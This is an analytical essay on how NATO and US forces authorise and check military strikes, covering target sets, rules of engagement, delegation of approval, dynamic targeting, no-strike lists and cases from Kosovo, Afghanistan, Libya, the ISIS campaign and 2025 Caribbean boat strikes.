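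Allies also bargained over the method of attack, which a target category as broad as "electric power" did not specify. When the United States wanted to hit Yugoslavia's electricity supply harder, France urged restraint. The United States offered a bomb that scatters carbon fibres to short-circuit power lines, and NATO used it in early May to cut the power temporarily. In the last two weeks of the war, NATO attacked the power system much more heavily and left most of Serbia without electricity for days.

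Many US officers thought all this was a bad way to fight. Some told GAO that the political limits made the campaign last two or three times longer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* reported that Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air operation, complained of France using a "red card" to remove groups of targets. William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense, replied that the allies would have accepted only a gradual campaign.

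Cohen's point is strong. GAO relied heavily on interviews with US officers, who could describe the delays they experienced but could only guess how a faster war would have gone. Before the war began, the Council might not have approved a plan for three months of bombing. Thirteen of the 19 allies sent aircraft, and GAO itself suggested that the departures from US doctrine may have helped keep the alliance united.

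Some legal arguments remained despite the extra reviews. In April 1999 NATO bombed Serbia's state broadcaster in Belgrade, killing sixteen people. NATO defended the attack by calling the station an organ of official propaganda, but Amnesty International considered the attack a violation of the laws of war. The station would fall under "adversary media" in today's example list, but that would not answer Amnesty's objection. Reviewers also missed the mistake that led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy.

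NATO has since dropped the term "red card holder" from its doctrine. It kept the national official with the power of veto.

### Afghanistan, 2008–09

NATO allies argued about how far to extend the bombing in Kosovo and about who belonged to a class of targets in Afghanistan. NATO led the International Security Assistance Force in Afghanistan, where the opium trade helped finance the Taliban insurgency the force was fighting.

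In October 2008 NATO defence ministers met in Budapest and agreed that NATO's force in Afghanistan could act with the Afghans against drug facilities and traffickers ("facilitators") that supported the insurgency. The agreement did not cover the drug trade as a whole, and each nation still had to authorise its own troops to take part.

In January 2009 the German magazine Der Spiegel disclosed guidance from General John Craddock, then SACEUR. Craddock had written that his subordinates no longer needed evidence that each trafficker or drug facility was a military objective. Two generals below him objected: Egon Ramms, the German head of the NATO headquarters responsible for Afghanistan, and David McKiernan, the American who commanded the force there. They thought the guidance went beyond what the ministers had agreed and could conflict with the law of war.

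Civilians lose their legal protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and supplying money does not normally count. A trafficker who carries bombs for the Taliban and pays for them by selling opium is taking part in the fighting. Another who sells opium and pays the Taliban a tax because they control the road also funds the insurgency, but he does not normally lose his protection by doing so.

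In its 2021 doctrine, NATO acknowledges that its members interpret direct participation in hostilities differently and tells commanders to judge it case by case. The US view that "war-sustaining" objects can be military objectives might make it easier to justify attacking a drug laboratory, but it does not make everyone who works there a fighter.

Governments had already been trying to control such labels. An earlier edition of NATO's targeting doctrine includes a member state's reservation about operations in Afghanistan. The state accepted military force against "terrorists" as adversaries only under the conditions and definition in rule of engagement (ROE) 429. The operation plan used the term "ROE defined forces". A version of that term is still on NATO's list of example sets, but it means almost nothing without the accompanying rule.

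Ministers had approved a class of targets on the condition that they were linked to the insurgency. Craddock tried to drop that condition, but two subordinates who knew what the ministers had agreed challenged him. His guidance did not take effect in its original form, and the condition remained. If the subordinates had quietly followed the guidance, the Council might have learned of the change only after the attacks.

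### Libya, 2011

In Libya, the main disagreement was over what purpose the targets were meant to serve. On 17 March 2011 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1973, which authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians under threat of attack, but excluded a foreign occupation force. The United States, France, Britain and others began bombing two days later. NATO took command of the whole operation on 31 March and ended it on 31 October.

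Strikes on tanks shelling a town were easy to justify under that mandate, but strikes on command centres in Tripoli were harder. NATO argued that destroying the centres protected civilians because Muammar Gaddafi's government used them to direct attacks. Critics, including Russia, argued that NATO had moved from protecting civilians to removing the government. Bombing a bunker could serve either aim, so approving "command and control" as a set would not have shown which one was intended.

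At the end of July, NATO attacked satellite dishes used by Libyan state television, arguing that the broadcasts incited violence against civilians. This choice of target suggests a narrower approach than in 1999, when NATO attacked a broadcaster's building in Belgrade, but it did not settle when propaganda makes a transmitter a military objective.

The Libyan operation also shows why national caveats make consensus easier to reach. In June 2011 Robert Gates, the US Secretary of Defense, complained that every ally had voted for the mission but fewer than a third had been willing to join the strikes. Germany, which had abstained in the Security Council vote on the resolution, let NATO take command but kept its own aircraft out of the bombing.

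## How do US commanders receive and delegate authority to attack?

When the United States fights outside NATO, its commanders have to read several orders together to learn what they may attack. No council votes on target sets. The President and the Secretary of Defense order the operation and set its aims. The rules of engagement identify the enemy and list the weapons and tactics that need special permission. The joint force commander then issues a list of time-sensitive targets and targeting guidance that ranks the enemy systems to attack.

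### How rules of engagement reach the troops

US operations abroad start from the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Secretary of Defense approves and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues. The Judge Advocate General's Legal Center and School's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference book for US Army lawyers, reprints the unclassified parts of the June 2005 edition, which was still current in 2020. Most of the enclosures on specific kinds of operations are secret.

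Each headquarters can add to the rules of engagement before passing them down. The combatant commander receives the rules approved by the President or Secretary, adds further measures and sends the result to the joint task force. If these rules allow artillery to fire at places that nobody is observing, and the task force commander thinks this too dangerous, he can restrict it before issuing the rules to his troops. Commanders must notify the Secretary when they tighten rules that the Secretary approved. A commander who wants looser rules must request them, and any headquarters that the request passes through can deny it.

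US commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic to carry out their mission unless a superior has restricted it. Some operations, weapons and tactics, however, first require permission from the President, the Secretary or the combatant commander. NATO takes almost the opposite approach to target sets, since its commanders may not attack a category of target that the Council has not approved. The US presumption concerns how commanders fight, but they still need authority to treat someone as the enemy.

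### Declaring a force hostile

US troops may always defend their unit against a hostile act or a demonstration of hostile intent. This is called conduct-based engagement because it depends on what a person is doing. Once the appropriate US authority declares a force hostile, troops may attack its members because they belong to it, which is called status-based engagement.

If an army has been declared a hostile force, US aircraft may attack its missile crew asleep beside a launcher without waiting for any sign of a launch. Without a declaration, they would normally need evidence of a threat, such as preparations to fire at a US ship. The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) reproduces an example from an Army collection of legal lessons in which an unarmed enemy soldier sees a US soldier and just stares at him. The recommended response is to shoot, because the enemy soldier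 belongs to a hostile force. Troops may not attack him if he is surrendering or is out of action because of wounds or sickness.

Conduct-based engagement requires more judgement about what is happening at the time. "Hostile intent" means a threat of imminent force against US forces or others they have orders to protect, or a threat of force to obstruct their mission. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, and soldiers at any level may decide whether a threat is imminent. At a checkpoint, they might use signs, lasers and warning shots to find out whether an approaching driver is an attacker or confused. If they have time, they should give people who pose a threat a chance to stop or withdraw. They may use more force than the attacker did, but not more than they need to respond decisively.

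Commanders can limit when individual soldiers fire in self-defence, but they cannot remove a unit's right to defend itself. Only the President or the Secretary can authorise US forces to defend another country's troops. That permission matters a great deal when local partners do most of the ground fighting, as in the war against Islamic State (ISIS). The Judge Advocate General's Legal Center and School warns that the line between self-defence and pursuing the mission is not always clear.

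A hostile declaration is the nearest US equivalent to approving a target set, and it has the same weakness. An official can declare an armed group hostile without knowing whether a particular man belongs to it. Uniforms often show membership in a war between states, but against insurgents, analysts may have to infer it from a man's behaviour over several months, which makes the distinction between status and conduct less clear.

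The US definition of a declared hostile force can include civilians, but a declaration cannot override the law of war. The opium traffickers in Afghanistan would have posed the same problem under US rules alone.

Soldiers often learn which forces are hostile from an unclassified pocket card. The Judge Advocate General's Legal Center and School suggests printing new cards in a different colour when the rules change, and collecting and destroying the old ones, so that soldiers don't rely on an outdated list.

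### Guidance for targets that cannot wait

The rules may allow attacks on far more targets than the force can reach. In its student guide, the Joint Targeting School (2017) advises planners to state in the operation plan which target sets or systems matter most and which attacks must come first. The joint force commander also gives guidance on munitions, restricted targets and the no-strike list.

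Component commanders can nominate targets for the time-sensitive list, but only the joint force commander can validate them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's examples of time-sensitive targets are a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction towards the force and a wanted enemy leader whose location has just become known.

For the mobile launcher, the commander would have to settle several questions beforehand:

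- who may attack it in each part of the operational area
- how much risk to civilians and friendly troops is acceptable
- whether destroying it immediately is worth the chance that two units attack it at once

The Joint Chiefs suggest that a commander might accept more risk to civilians when attacking weapons of mass destruction in a major war than in a limited operation. Proportionality applies in both, but destroying a missile that could kill thousands offers a larger expected military advantage.

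### Who may approve which attack

The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend giving authority over time-sensitive targets to the command post that has the best information and can speak directly to the crews. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* applies the same principle to dynamic targeting generally. A joint force commander can delegate authority over time-sensitive targets to the air component commander, who can in turn delegate it to the director of the air operations centre or the officer running current operations there. For strikes already in the day's approved air plan, engagement authority normally passes to the aircrew, who must follow the restrictions issued with the plan.

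Senior commanders seldom delegate everything. They can reserve decisions according to:

- **Target type.** A power grid that serves both an airbase and a city may need higher approval, as may factories, bridges and broadcasting stations.
- **Location.** An attack near a neighbouring country's border might need approval from Washington, while the combatant commander might keep control of attacks beside a hospital or ancient temple.
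- **Expected civilian harm.** A higher estimate can send the decision to a more senior officer.
- **Weapon.** The rules may name a particular approval authority for cluster bombs or anti-personnel mines.

These conditions can overlap. A major with authority to approve attacks on launchers may lose that authority if a launcher is parked beside a school. A colonel with authority to approve attacks in the school's neighbourhood may still need permission to use the only suitable weapon.

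Staffs also have to find all the conditions on the authority to attack. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that the formal rules of engagement should in theory include every restriction on targeting but do not always do so. Some restrictions appear only in target folders, daily instructions to aircrews or amendments to the operation order, so an officer could follow the main rules and still miss a limit on his own authority. In Afghanistan, NATO and US rules were in effect in the same area, and aircrews had to know which applied to their mission and who could authorise an attack.

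### Sensitive targets

The sensitive target approval and review (STAR) process sends certain proposed attacks to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list four concerns that can make a target sensitive: a high probability of collateral damage, political or diplomatic consequences, environmental harm, and hostile public reaction.

Combatant commanders normally write the detailed criteria into their plans, orders or rules of engagement. Staffs compare a proposed attack with those criteria and refer it upwards if it meets them. If the President or Secretary approves, permission passes back down the chain of command to the component that will carry out the attack. The governing instruction, CJCSI 3122.06, is classified, so the public cannot see what a referral must contain or how long the review may take. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral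 Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing released in a lawsuit over drone strikes, lists the instruction as a reference.

This arrangement lets combatant commanders influence which of their own decisions reach their superiors. The President and Secretary can correct criteria that are too loose, but only if they notice the problem when they review the plan. Otherwise, they might discover it only after an attack that nobody referred to them.

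### How far down authority has gone

Under President Barack Obama, the White House kept close control of counterterrorism strikes outside conventional war zones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Policy for Deadly RPA Strikes Released* describes his guidance of 22 May 2013, which required several agencies to review a proposed target before he made the final decision. For the most important terrorist targets, officials needed "near certainty" that they had identified the right person and that no non-combatants would be hurt.

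The process was slow by design. According to The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016), lawyers from the agencies and the National Security Council reviewed each plan first. Senior officials from the State, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments, the CIA and other bodies then considered it. The plan had to set out the legal and policy case for a strike, the aircraft and surveillance involved, and how long the authority would last.

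The Intercept's *The Kill Chain* reports that, according to a military slide, President Obama approved each target but not each strike, though some news accounts had described him as personally signing off on strikes. Someone lower in the chain of command still had to judge whether the target was there and who was with him.

Under President Joe Biden, the White House also reviewed plans for whole countries. Its *Presidential Policy Memorandum* required these "country plans" to go through two committees of senior officials and then to the President, and any change had to go through the same process. Approving a country plan is more like approving a NATO target set than approving a named person as a target, because the plan sets the terms for attacks that officials have not yet proposed.

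The war against ISIS also began with fairly centralised control. US bombing started in Iraq in August 2014 and extended to Syria in September. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reports that the head of US Central Command, whose headquarters was in Tampa, Florida, originally had to decide how much risk was acceptable in any strike that might cause civilian casualties. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reports that commanders had also located seven ISIS headquarters buildings in Raqqa, the group's Syrian stronghold, but kept them off limits.

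Central Command began delegating decisions on strikes that were riskier for civilians in autumn 2015. The change became public in April 2016, when a coalition spokesman, Colonel Steve Warren, said the task force commander or his deputy could now approve them. In Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016), Warren added that lower-ranking officers could decide in some cases, depending on how many civilians were at risk. The most dangerous strikes might still go to Central Command's headquarters in Tampa for approval.

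Pilots dropped a record number of bombs for a single month that November, the news site i360Gov reported. Faster approval may have contributed, but the coalition had also begun a larger campaign against ISIS's oil business, so the figure does not show how much delegation mattered. Not all targeting decisions moved down to junior officers. In early 2017, as Iraqi forces fought for Mosul, targeting staff still briefed targets to a commanding general for approval before strike cells in Baghdad or Erbil took over, according to CENTCOM's *Fires Team brings coalition together for Operation Inherent Resolve* (2017).

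The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes* describes a directive that President Donald Trump's Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, signed in February 2025. It eased White House oversight of raids and airstrikes abroad and let forces target a wider range of people than the senior leaders of terrorist groups. A government could delegate approval without expanding who can be targeted, or do the reverse, but making both changes gives commanders more discretion over a larger class of people.

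Hegseth also kept some authority to attack for himself. On 2 September 2025, US forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the administration said was carrying drugs. Hegseth was the target engagement authority, a role that normally belongs to a task force commander or someone that commander designates. A second strike killed survivors of the first. Even with a cabinet member in charge, there was a dispute about who had decided to launch the second strike. The White House said that Admiral Frank Bradley had ordered it under authority from Hegseth.

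*Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*, by the US watchdog group POGO, compares the boat strikes with the Joint Chiefs' definition of a sensitive target. The comparison shows a problem with giving the Secretary engagement authority. Referring a sensitive target to him is supposed to bring in someone more senior than the officer who wants to attack. If he already holds the authority, only the President is senior enough to make that second decision, and military lawyers have to question a cabinet member rather than a general.

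### Should commanders delegate more?

The usual argument for delegation is speed. Warren said the task force could strike faster because it no longer had to send requests "all the way to Tampa". An ISIS commander driving along an open road might be easy to hit without hurting anyone else, but only for a few minutes. If approval arrives after he reaches a town, the attack is more dangerous to civilians.

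The U.S. Air Force also supports delegating authority because an enemy better equipped than ISIS might jam or destroy US communications, leaving units unable to ask for permission to attack. It therefore wants lower commanders to practise making decisions from their superior's stated intent. A unit that loses contact before receiving delegated authority can still defend itself, but it may have to let an enemy launcher escape.

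Some critics thought political caution was prolonging the war. In The Washington Times (2016), a former combat pilot praised the campaign's efforts to limit civilian casualties but blamed the administration's policies for delaying the defeat of ISIS. His argument is serious because civilians under ISIS rule also suffered while the war continued. It would be stronger with evidence that more permissive approvals would have shortened the war, and an estimate of by how much.

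One reason to keep authority at higher levels is that a captain can judge whether a bomb will stop an enemy gun but is poorly placed to judge its political effects, such as the loss of a US ally or base. Central control also makes decisions more consistent. If five officers can approve similar attacks, civilians in one district may face more danger than those in the next because a different officer is on duty.

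Distance from the fighting can also help. Military Times describes a militant firing a machine gun from a rooftop in Ramadi while residents may be on the floors below. The soldiers under fire know how urgent the threat is, but they may know nothing about the residents. A headquarters with hours of surveillance video might know more about the building, and its staff are not being shot at. Or it might have only a poor aerial view and not know how close the soldiers are to being killed.

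Local knowledge is a good reason to delegate authority to attack only when the person on the spot has the knowledge the decision requires. For a depot that will still be there next week, a higher review usually does little harm, although repeated reviews can wreck a coordinated plan, as happened in Kosovo. For a launcher that may soon move, even a short review can amount to a refusal. It makes sense to delegate more authority over fleeting targets, with clear limits on location, weapon and expected harm, and to require referral to a higher commander when those limits no longer fit the facts. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask commanders to explain how much risk they will tolerate, so that officers on the scene can act on the commander's intent, rather than guess at it, when there is no time for full coordination.

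## What happens when a target appears that was not planned for?

How much staffs can check in the launcher's twenty minutes depends largely on the work they did before it left the shed. If analysts have studied the launcher for months, they may only need to quickly confirm a few details. If nobody knew it existed, a handful of people have to do in minutes most of the work that took weeks for the fuel depot.

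### Four kinds of target

The Joint Chiefs of Staff sort targets into four kinds by how far planning has progressed, so a launcher could be any of the four. Deliberate targeting produces scheduled and on-call targets, while dynamic targeting handles unscheduled and unanticipated ones.

| Kind | Example | What staffs have done before anyone sees it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | A launcher in its garrison, with an attack set for 4 a.m. | Developed and validated the target, chosen a weapon, estimated civilian harm and obtained approval | Confirm that nothing important has changed |
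| On-call | A launcher that moves between known hiding places, with an armed aircraft waiting | Much the same, but without a set time | Locate it and check what is around it |
| Unscheduled | A launcher that analysts thought was broken, now driving down a road | Developed and validated the target, but perhaps not planned an attack | Decide whether to attack now, with what weapon and at what risk to civilians |
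| Unanticipated | A launcher that nobody knew the enemy had | Issued general guidance on launchers, at most | Establish what it is, validate it and plan the attack |

A target can be unscheduled because nobody nominated it, it missed the prioritised list, or staffs didn't expect to be able to reach it. The fuel depot would be unscheduled if it missed the list and a commander still decided to attack it that day.

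Fixed targets can also need quick action when the situation changes. The U.S. Air Force gives the example of a bridge that a ground commander wants destroyed at a set time to trap enemy troops. If the troops arrive early and are about to cross and attack, the commander may need the bridge destroyed immediately.

Earlier checks also cover some facts better than others. A good file on an on-call launcher can describe its missile, crew and usual routes, but it can't show whether civilians are near the place where it happens to stop.

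### From detection to attack

US doctrine divides dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Staffs can repeat steps or work on several at once.

| Step | Input | Decision | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Priorities, collection plans and sensor reports | Could this be a target that needs quick action? | A potential target |
| Fix | The potential target and more sensor data | What is it, where is it and how long is there to act? | Positive identification, an accurate location and a time estimate |
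| Track | The identified target and its movements | Which sensors should keep watching it? | An unbroken track and an updated time estimate |
| Target | The located target, the restrictions and the forces available | Is it valid, and should anyone attack it? If so, how? | A validated target, an estimate of civilian harm and an approved attack |
| Engage | The approval and the chosen method | Has anything changed that should stop the attack? | An order and an attack |
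| Assess | The attack | Did it work? | A first damage report and perhaps a recommendation to attack again |

Suppose a drone's camera shows a long vehicle leaving a shed. The Joint Chiefs call a detection like this an "emerging target" if it merits evaluation. Staff may match it to an existing plan, treat it as a new potential target, or pass it to the deliberate process if it can wait. They may also keep looking, discard it, or put it on the no-strike list if it is a protected object.

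The vehicle might be a launcher, a crane or a lorry carrying pipes. In the fix step, analysts use other sensors to identify it and estimate how long they have, which depends on how long it will stay in one place and how long they will be able to recognise it. If it is about to join a column of similar lorries, the time in which they can recognise it may run out first.

If the drone then loses sight of the vehicle behind a hill, staff will probably have to fix it again, because a different vehicle could come out on the other side. NATO also uses the track step to study the normal movements of civilians nearby.

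The "target" step begins with validation, so the launcher has to pass the same test as the depot, although staff may know less about the launcher. The Joint Chiefs refer here to "vetted entities", which again makes vetting sound compulsory, but outside agencies could hardly vote on an unexpected launcher in twenty minutes.

The same step includes choosing a weapon, clearing the airspace, estimating civilian harm and obtaining approval. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that this can take a long time, so they let staff start some of the work during earlier steps. A lawyer can review the restrictions while analysts are still studying the vehicle, but nobody can finish validating the vehicle as a target until the analysts have identified it.

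NATO requires staffs to complete development and validation for unexpected targets, and component commands to ensure that any target they pass to a unit has been validated. Its short description of the target step doesn't mention validation, so an officer who read only the description of the steps could miss these requirements.

In the engage step, the component confirms that the crew has received and understood the order. Checks of the target area continue during the attack, so the crew can still stop if a bus pulls up beside the launcher. In the assess step, staff take a first look at the damage. The Joint Chiefs generally don't want staff to recommend another attack based on such early information, except after a confirmed miss. Before assessment, NATO adds an "exploit" step, in which forces take advantage of any opportunity the attack creates.

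Planned targets also go through these six steps, mainly to confirm earlier decisions. An aircraft with both sensors and weapons may be able to complete all six itself with much less outside coordination, which saves time but leaves fewer people to notice a mistake.

The detailed US procedures are in a manual that the US armed services share, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), which has restricted distribution. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long a crew must normally watch a vehicle, or what staff must record when they validate a target in five minutes.

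The Joint Chiefs describe one real attack, in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan in September 2003. US forces had already studied the target's habits, used radio broadcasts and posters to tell civilians to avoid the area, and drafted press statements. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources located the target outside a remote village. Staff used aerial imagery to assess the risk of collateral damage, and the crew of an AC-130 gunship identified the target, received clearance and attacked.

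The force reported eight enemy dead. A drone then spotted about 25 Taliban fighters leaving through a narrow valley, and staff used the sighting to plan further attacks. The account comes from a military magazine article and offers no independent evidence of who the dead were, but it does show that much of a "dynamic" attack can be prepared before the target appears.

### NATO's matrix of decisions made in advance

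For time-sensitive targets, the Joint Chiefs say the key is "performing as much coordination and decision making as possible in advance". NATO records many of these decisions in a time-sensitive target matrix, which the joint force commander approves. Every entry must fall within a target set that the North Atlantic Council has approved. NATO also tells commanders to limit the number of categories, because prioritizing too many targets makes the priorities much less useful.

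NATO publishes a sample matrix with five entries. This table shows three of them and adds a last column for what staffs would still have to decide on the day.

| Matrix column | High-threat surface-to-air missile | Loaded Scud launcher | Threatening national leadership | Left for the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 1, immediate | 3, immediate | 4, as soon as possible | Which target is most urgent now |
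| Target set | Air defence forces | Missiles | Political leadership | Whether this object or person belongs to it |
| Desired effect | Destroy it or its capabilities | Destroy or detain | Kill or detain | Which effect is feasible and lawful |
| Engagement authority | Component command | Joint force commander | SACEUR | Whether to approve this attack |
| Rule of engagement | 231 | 231 | 183 and 255 | Whether the facts meet the rule |
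| Risk to friendly forces | High | High | High | Whether the actual risk is acceptable |
| Authorised collateral damage | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 5 | The estimate for this place and weapon |
| Positive identification | Intelligence and operations staff | Intelligence and operations staff | Intelligence staff | Whether the evidence is good enough |
| Remarks | Engage with any available asset if it threatens planned air missions | Engage with any available asset if NATO forces or key infrastructure are in range | Limit the leader's control or capture the leader | Whether the condition applies |
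| Coordination | Time-sensitive target staff | Time-sensitive target staff | Time-sensitive target staff | Which unit acts and who must keep clear |

A Scud is a Soviet-designed ballistic missile. If a Scud launcher appears, nobody has to debate whether missiles are an approved target set or whether the launcher should take priority over the day's planned targets. Intelligence and operations staff still have to establish that the vehicle is a launcher and that it is loaded. A launcher that has just fired its only missile no longer fits the entry. It may still be a lawful target, but staff would need to handle it as an ordinary dynamic target.

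Staff must then work out whether NATO forces or key infrastructure are in range of the loaded Scuds. If so, the joint force commander decides whether to attack, because the matrix gives the component command no authority to do so, even if one of its aircraft is already overhead. A legal adviser and a political adviser should be available. The coordination staff find a suitable unit, but a national representative may still refuse to let their country's aircraft take part.

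The component command can approve an attack on the air-defence missile on its own authority, up to collateral damage level 4. The Scud entry allows a higher level of collateral damage and puts a more senior officer in charge. NATO doesn't explain the difference. A likely reason is that the air-defence missile mainly threatens the component's own aircraft, so the people flying the missions can judge the danger quickly.

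The leadership entry is the least clear. NATO lists killing or detention as the desired effect, but in the remarks it mentions only capturing the leader or limiting the leader's control. A separate entry for military leaders allows killing only if detention is not possible. Read literally, the sample is more permissive about killing politicians than generals, which is probably unintended. SACEUR would have to resolve this and decide whether the person was a lawful target. A president who commands the armed forces might be one, but a finance minister normally would not.

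The public also can't tell what evidence or conduct rule 231 requires, because NATO gives the rule numbers in its targeting doctrine but not the text of the rules.

### When the launcher stops beside a clinic

If the loaded Scud launcher stops beside a working clinic, the clinic keeps its protection and the launcher is still a potential target. The launcher's priority, target set and rule of engagement stay the same, but several of the decisions left to be made on the day become harder.

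Staff may need more evidence to identify the vehicle, since NATO expects the amount a commander requires to depend partly on location. They also need a new estimate of civilian harm, because one made for an empty road no longer applies. The nearest aircraft no longer counts as "any available asset" if it carries only a large bomb. A smaller weapon might work, or the drone could track the launcher until it drives away.

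The decision might also go to someone more senior. Level 5 is the top of the collateral damage scale, so the level alone wouldn't send the Scud decision above the joint force commander. The commander might still have to refer the attack because of the operation's casualty threshold, or because the clinic makes the target sensitive. For the air-defence missile, moving from level 4 to level 5 would be enough to put the attack beyond the component command's authority.

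Whoever approves the attack must still judge whether the expected harm to the clinic's patients and staff is excessive. The reason to attack is stronger if the crew is raising the missile to fire at a crowded port than if they have covered it with a tarpaulin for the night. The commander can't settle this in a matrix weeks earlier, because it depends on what the launcher's crew and the people in the clinic are doing at the time.

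### Accepting more risk within the law

NATO lets a joint force commander accept more risk to attack some time-sensitive targets as soon as forces detect them. Staff have to consider the risk to their own forces, the risk to the success of the operation and the risk of collateral damage. The "high" risk level in the sample matrix covers only risk to friendly forces, such as friendly fire or the diversion of aircraft from other work, and does not permit anyone to accept a high risk to civilians.

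The extra risk depends on how the commander has designated the target. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Targeting* (1997), an earlier manual for all four US services, gives the example of an aircrew that happens to pass an exposed enemy command vehicle. The vehicle is only a target of opportunity unless a commander has already made such vehicles a high priority.

The same manual let forces bypass normal coordination in rare cases that the joint force commander had identified, such as ballistic missiles armed with weapons of mass destruction. The commander first had to weigh the threat against the risk of friendly fire. The exception applied to coordination between parts of the force and did not excuse anyone from deciding whether an attack was lawful.

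NATO allows commanders to accept higher risk only if the attack complies with the law of armed conflict, so proportionality and the duty to take feasible precautions still apply.

Commanders may be unable to wait an hour for a second drone if the launcher's crew is about to fire, but waiting may be easy if the crew has gone to sleep, even though the launcher is still on the time-sensitive list. Commanders should base the speed of the checks on what the launcher is doing now, not on its label. They also have to consider the danger of waiting, since a missile they fail to stop could kill civilians elsewhere.

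### Where joint targeting stops

Some actions against an adversary, including those in close combat, happen too quickly for either deliberate or dynamic targeting. NATO calls these "combat engagement", unless they are in self-defence. For example, a platoon advancing on a ridge finds a machine gun blocking its way and calls for mortar fire. The platoon is pursuing its mission, so it must follow the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement that the Council has approved, but it doesn't have to put the machine gun through the six steps.

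Self-defence is a separate exception. NATO allows forces to engage something on the no-strike list in self-defence, provided they respect the specific legal protections that apply. Belgium insisted in its reservation that the law of armed conflict still applies when forces defend themselves, and it objected to a diagram in the doctrine because it thought the diagram should show that law covering more of the area marked self-defence.

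The boundary matters because these attacks receive fewer checks. They may go ahead without a target folder, validation by a separate staff or a formal estimate of civilian harm. Soldiers must still distinguish fighters from civilians and take feasible precautions, but one officer may have to make every judgement while under fire.

That is reasonable for the platoon. It is harder to justify if drone operators have watched a suspicious lorry for an hour and then describe attacking it as self-defence of troops several kilometres away. The lorry may have suddenly become a threat, but if the operators had time to identify it, consult a lawyer and estimate the harm, they could have completed most of the dynamic targeting process.

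NATO's definition of combat engagement is a useful test because it applies only when the other procedures are not feasible. But it sets no time threshold, and the people who decide that there is no time for the checks may be the people responsible for doing them. Anyone reviewing the attack later needs to know when the operators first saw the lorry, what changed before they fired, and which procedure they thought they were using.

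## What must still be checked before each strike?

Even if governments approved missiles as a target set months ago, somebody must still check each launcher before attacking it, except in close combat or self-defence.

| Safeguard | When it applies | Question for the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Approved target set | Once, for the class | May this operation attack missile forces at all? |
| Rules of engagement | Once, for the class, with later amendments | Where, when and how may forces attack them? |
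| Engagement authority | Once, for the class | Which commander may approve an attack? |
| Positive identification | Every attack | Is this vehicle really a launcher, and where exactly is it? |
| List checks | Every attack | Is anything here protected or under restrictions? |
| Validation | Every target, and again if the facts change | Does it meet the commander's guidance, the law and the rules? |
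| Harm estimate | Every attack | What might this weapon do to civilians here? |
| Cancellation | Until nobody can stop the weapon | Has anyone learned something that rules out the attack? |

### Positive identification

Under NATO's definition, a target is positively identified when observation and analysis give "reasonable certainty" that it is a valid military objective. Crews and analysts may rely on what they see, a vehicle's electronic signals or, for a person, biometric data. They must establish the target's function and location.

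Analysts can know exactly where a building is without knowing what it is for. They can measure its coordinates and state the margin of error, but they can't measure in the same way whether the people inside work for the army. The bombs that struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, for example, hit exactly the building the planners had chosen. Similarly, analysts might locate a mobile phone to within a few metres without knowing who is carrying it.

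More evidence of a target's location doesn't establish its function. A second camera that shows the same long vehicle on the same road helps confirm its position, but may not help show whether it carries a missile or pipes. A target's function can also change while its location stays the same, for instance if the army moves out of the fuel depot.

NATO puts no percentage on "reasonable certainty". The operation plan contains identification criteria, and the joint force commander sets the minimum evidence for time-sensitive targets. The commander might want several sources in a city but only one in open desert. The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise include identification criteria in the commander's targeting guidance. This flexibility is sensible, but investigators can learn little from a later statement that a crew "had positive identification" unless they also know what the commander required.

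### No-strike and restricted lists

NATO staffs draw the first version of the no-strike list from a shared database that covers places in the region and is maintained by SHAPE with help from member states. NATO may also ask a partner country hosting the operation for its own list of protected sites. The North Atlantic Council designates entries because international law protects them or governments want to spare them for policy reasons. SHAPE runs the overall process, while the joint force commander normally owns the list during the operation. The operation plan specifies how nations and staffs can propose entries and who may amend them.

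How an entry can be removed depends on why it was listed. Governments can change their minds about a television tower they listed only as a matter of policy, but a working hospital keeps its legal protection even if they delete it from the database.

A place does not need to be on the no-strike list to be legally protected. A clinic that opened last week has the same protection as one that analysts recorded years ago. The list also helps only if the people directing the attack consult it, which US forces failed to do in 2015 before attacking a listed hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan.

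A listed site can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. If the Council or SACEUR put the site on the list, forces need approval to take it off the list before they attack. NATO gives schools as an example, because most members have endorsed the Safe Schools Declaration, a political commitment to protect education during war. Even after a site loses its protection, NATO expects it to remain a sensitive target.

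The restricted target list contains only valid military targets. Suppose the enemy puts a radar beside an ancient temple. The temple belongs on the no-strike list, and the radar could go on the restricted list with a ban on large bombs. The temple's listing does not make the radar immune from attack, but staff must consider what an attack on the radar would do to the temple.

### Lawyers, cancellation and records

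NATO requires at least one legal adviser on the staff that manages the normal targeting cycle. The smaller cells that handle time-sensitive targets must include at least experts in fires (the use of weapons), intelligence and targeting. They need only "timely access" to a lawyer, so the lawyer might be on the telephone during the fastest attacks.

That may be enough if the lawyer has already reviewed the rules and the time-sensitive target matrix, and the commander has had the legal training NATO requires. It works poorly when the facts are disputed, because NATO expects legal advisers to ask for particular pieces of intelligence, and an adviser who joins the call with one minute of the twenty left has little time to do so.

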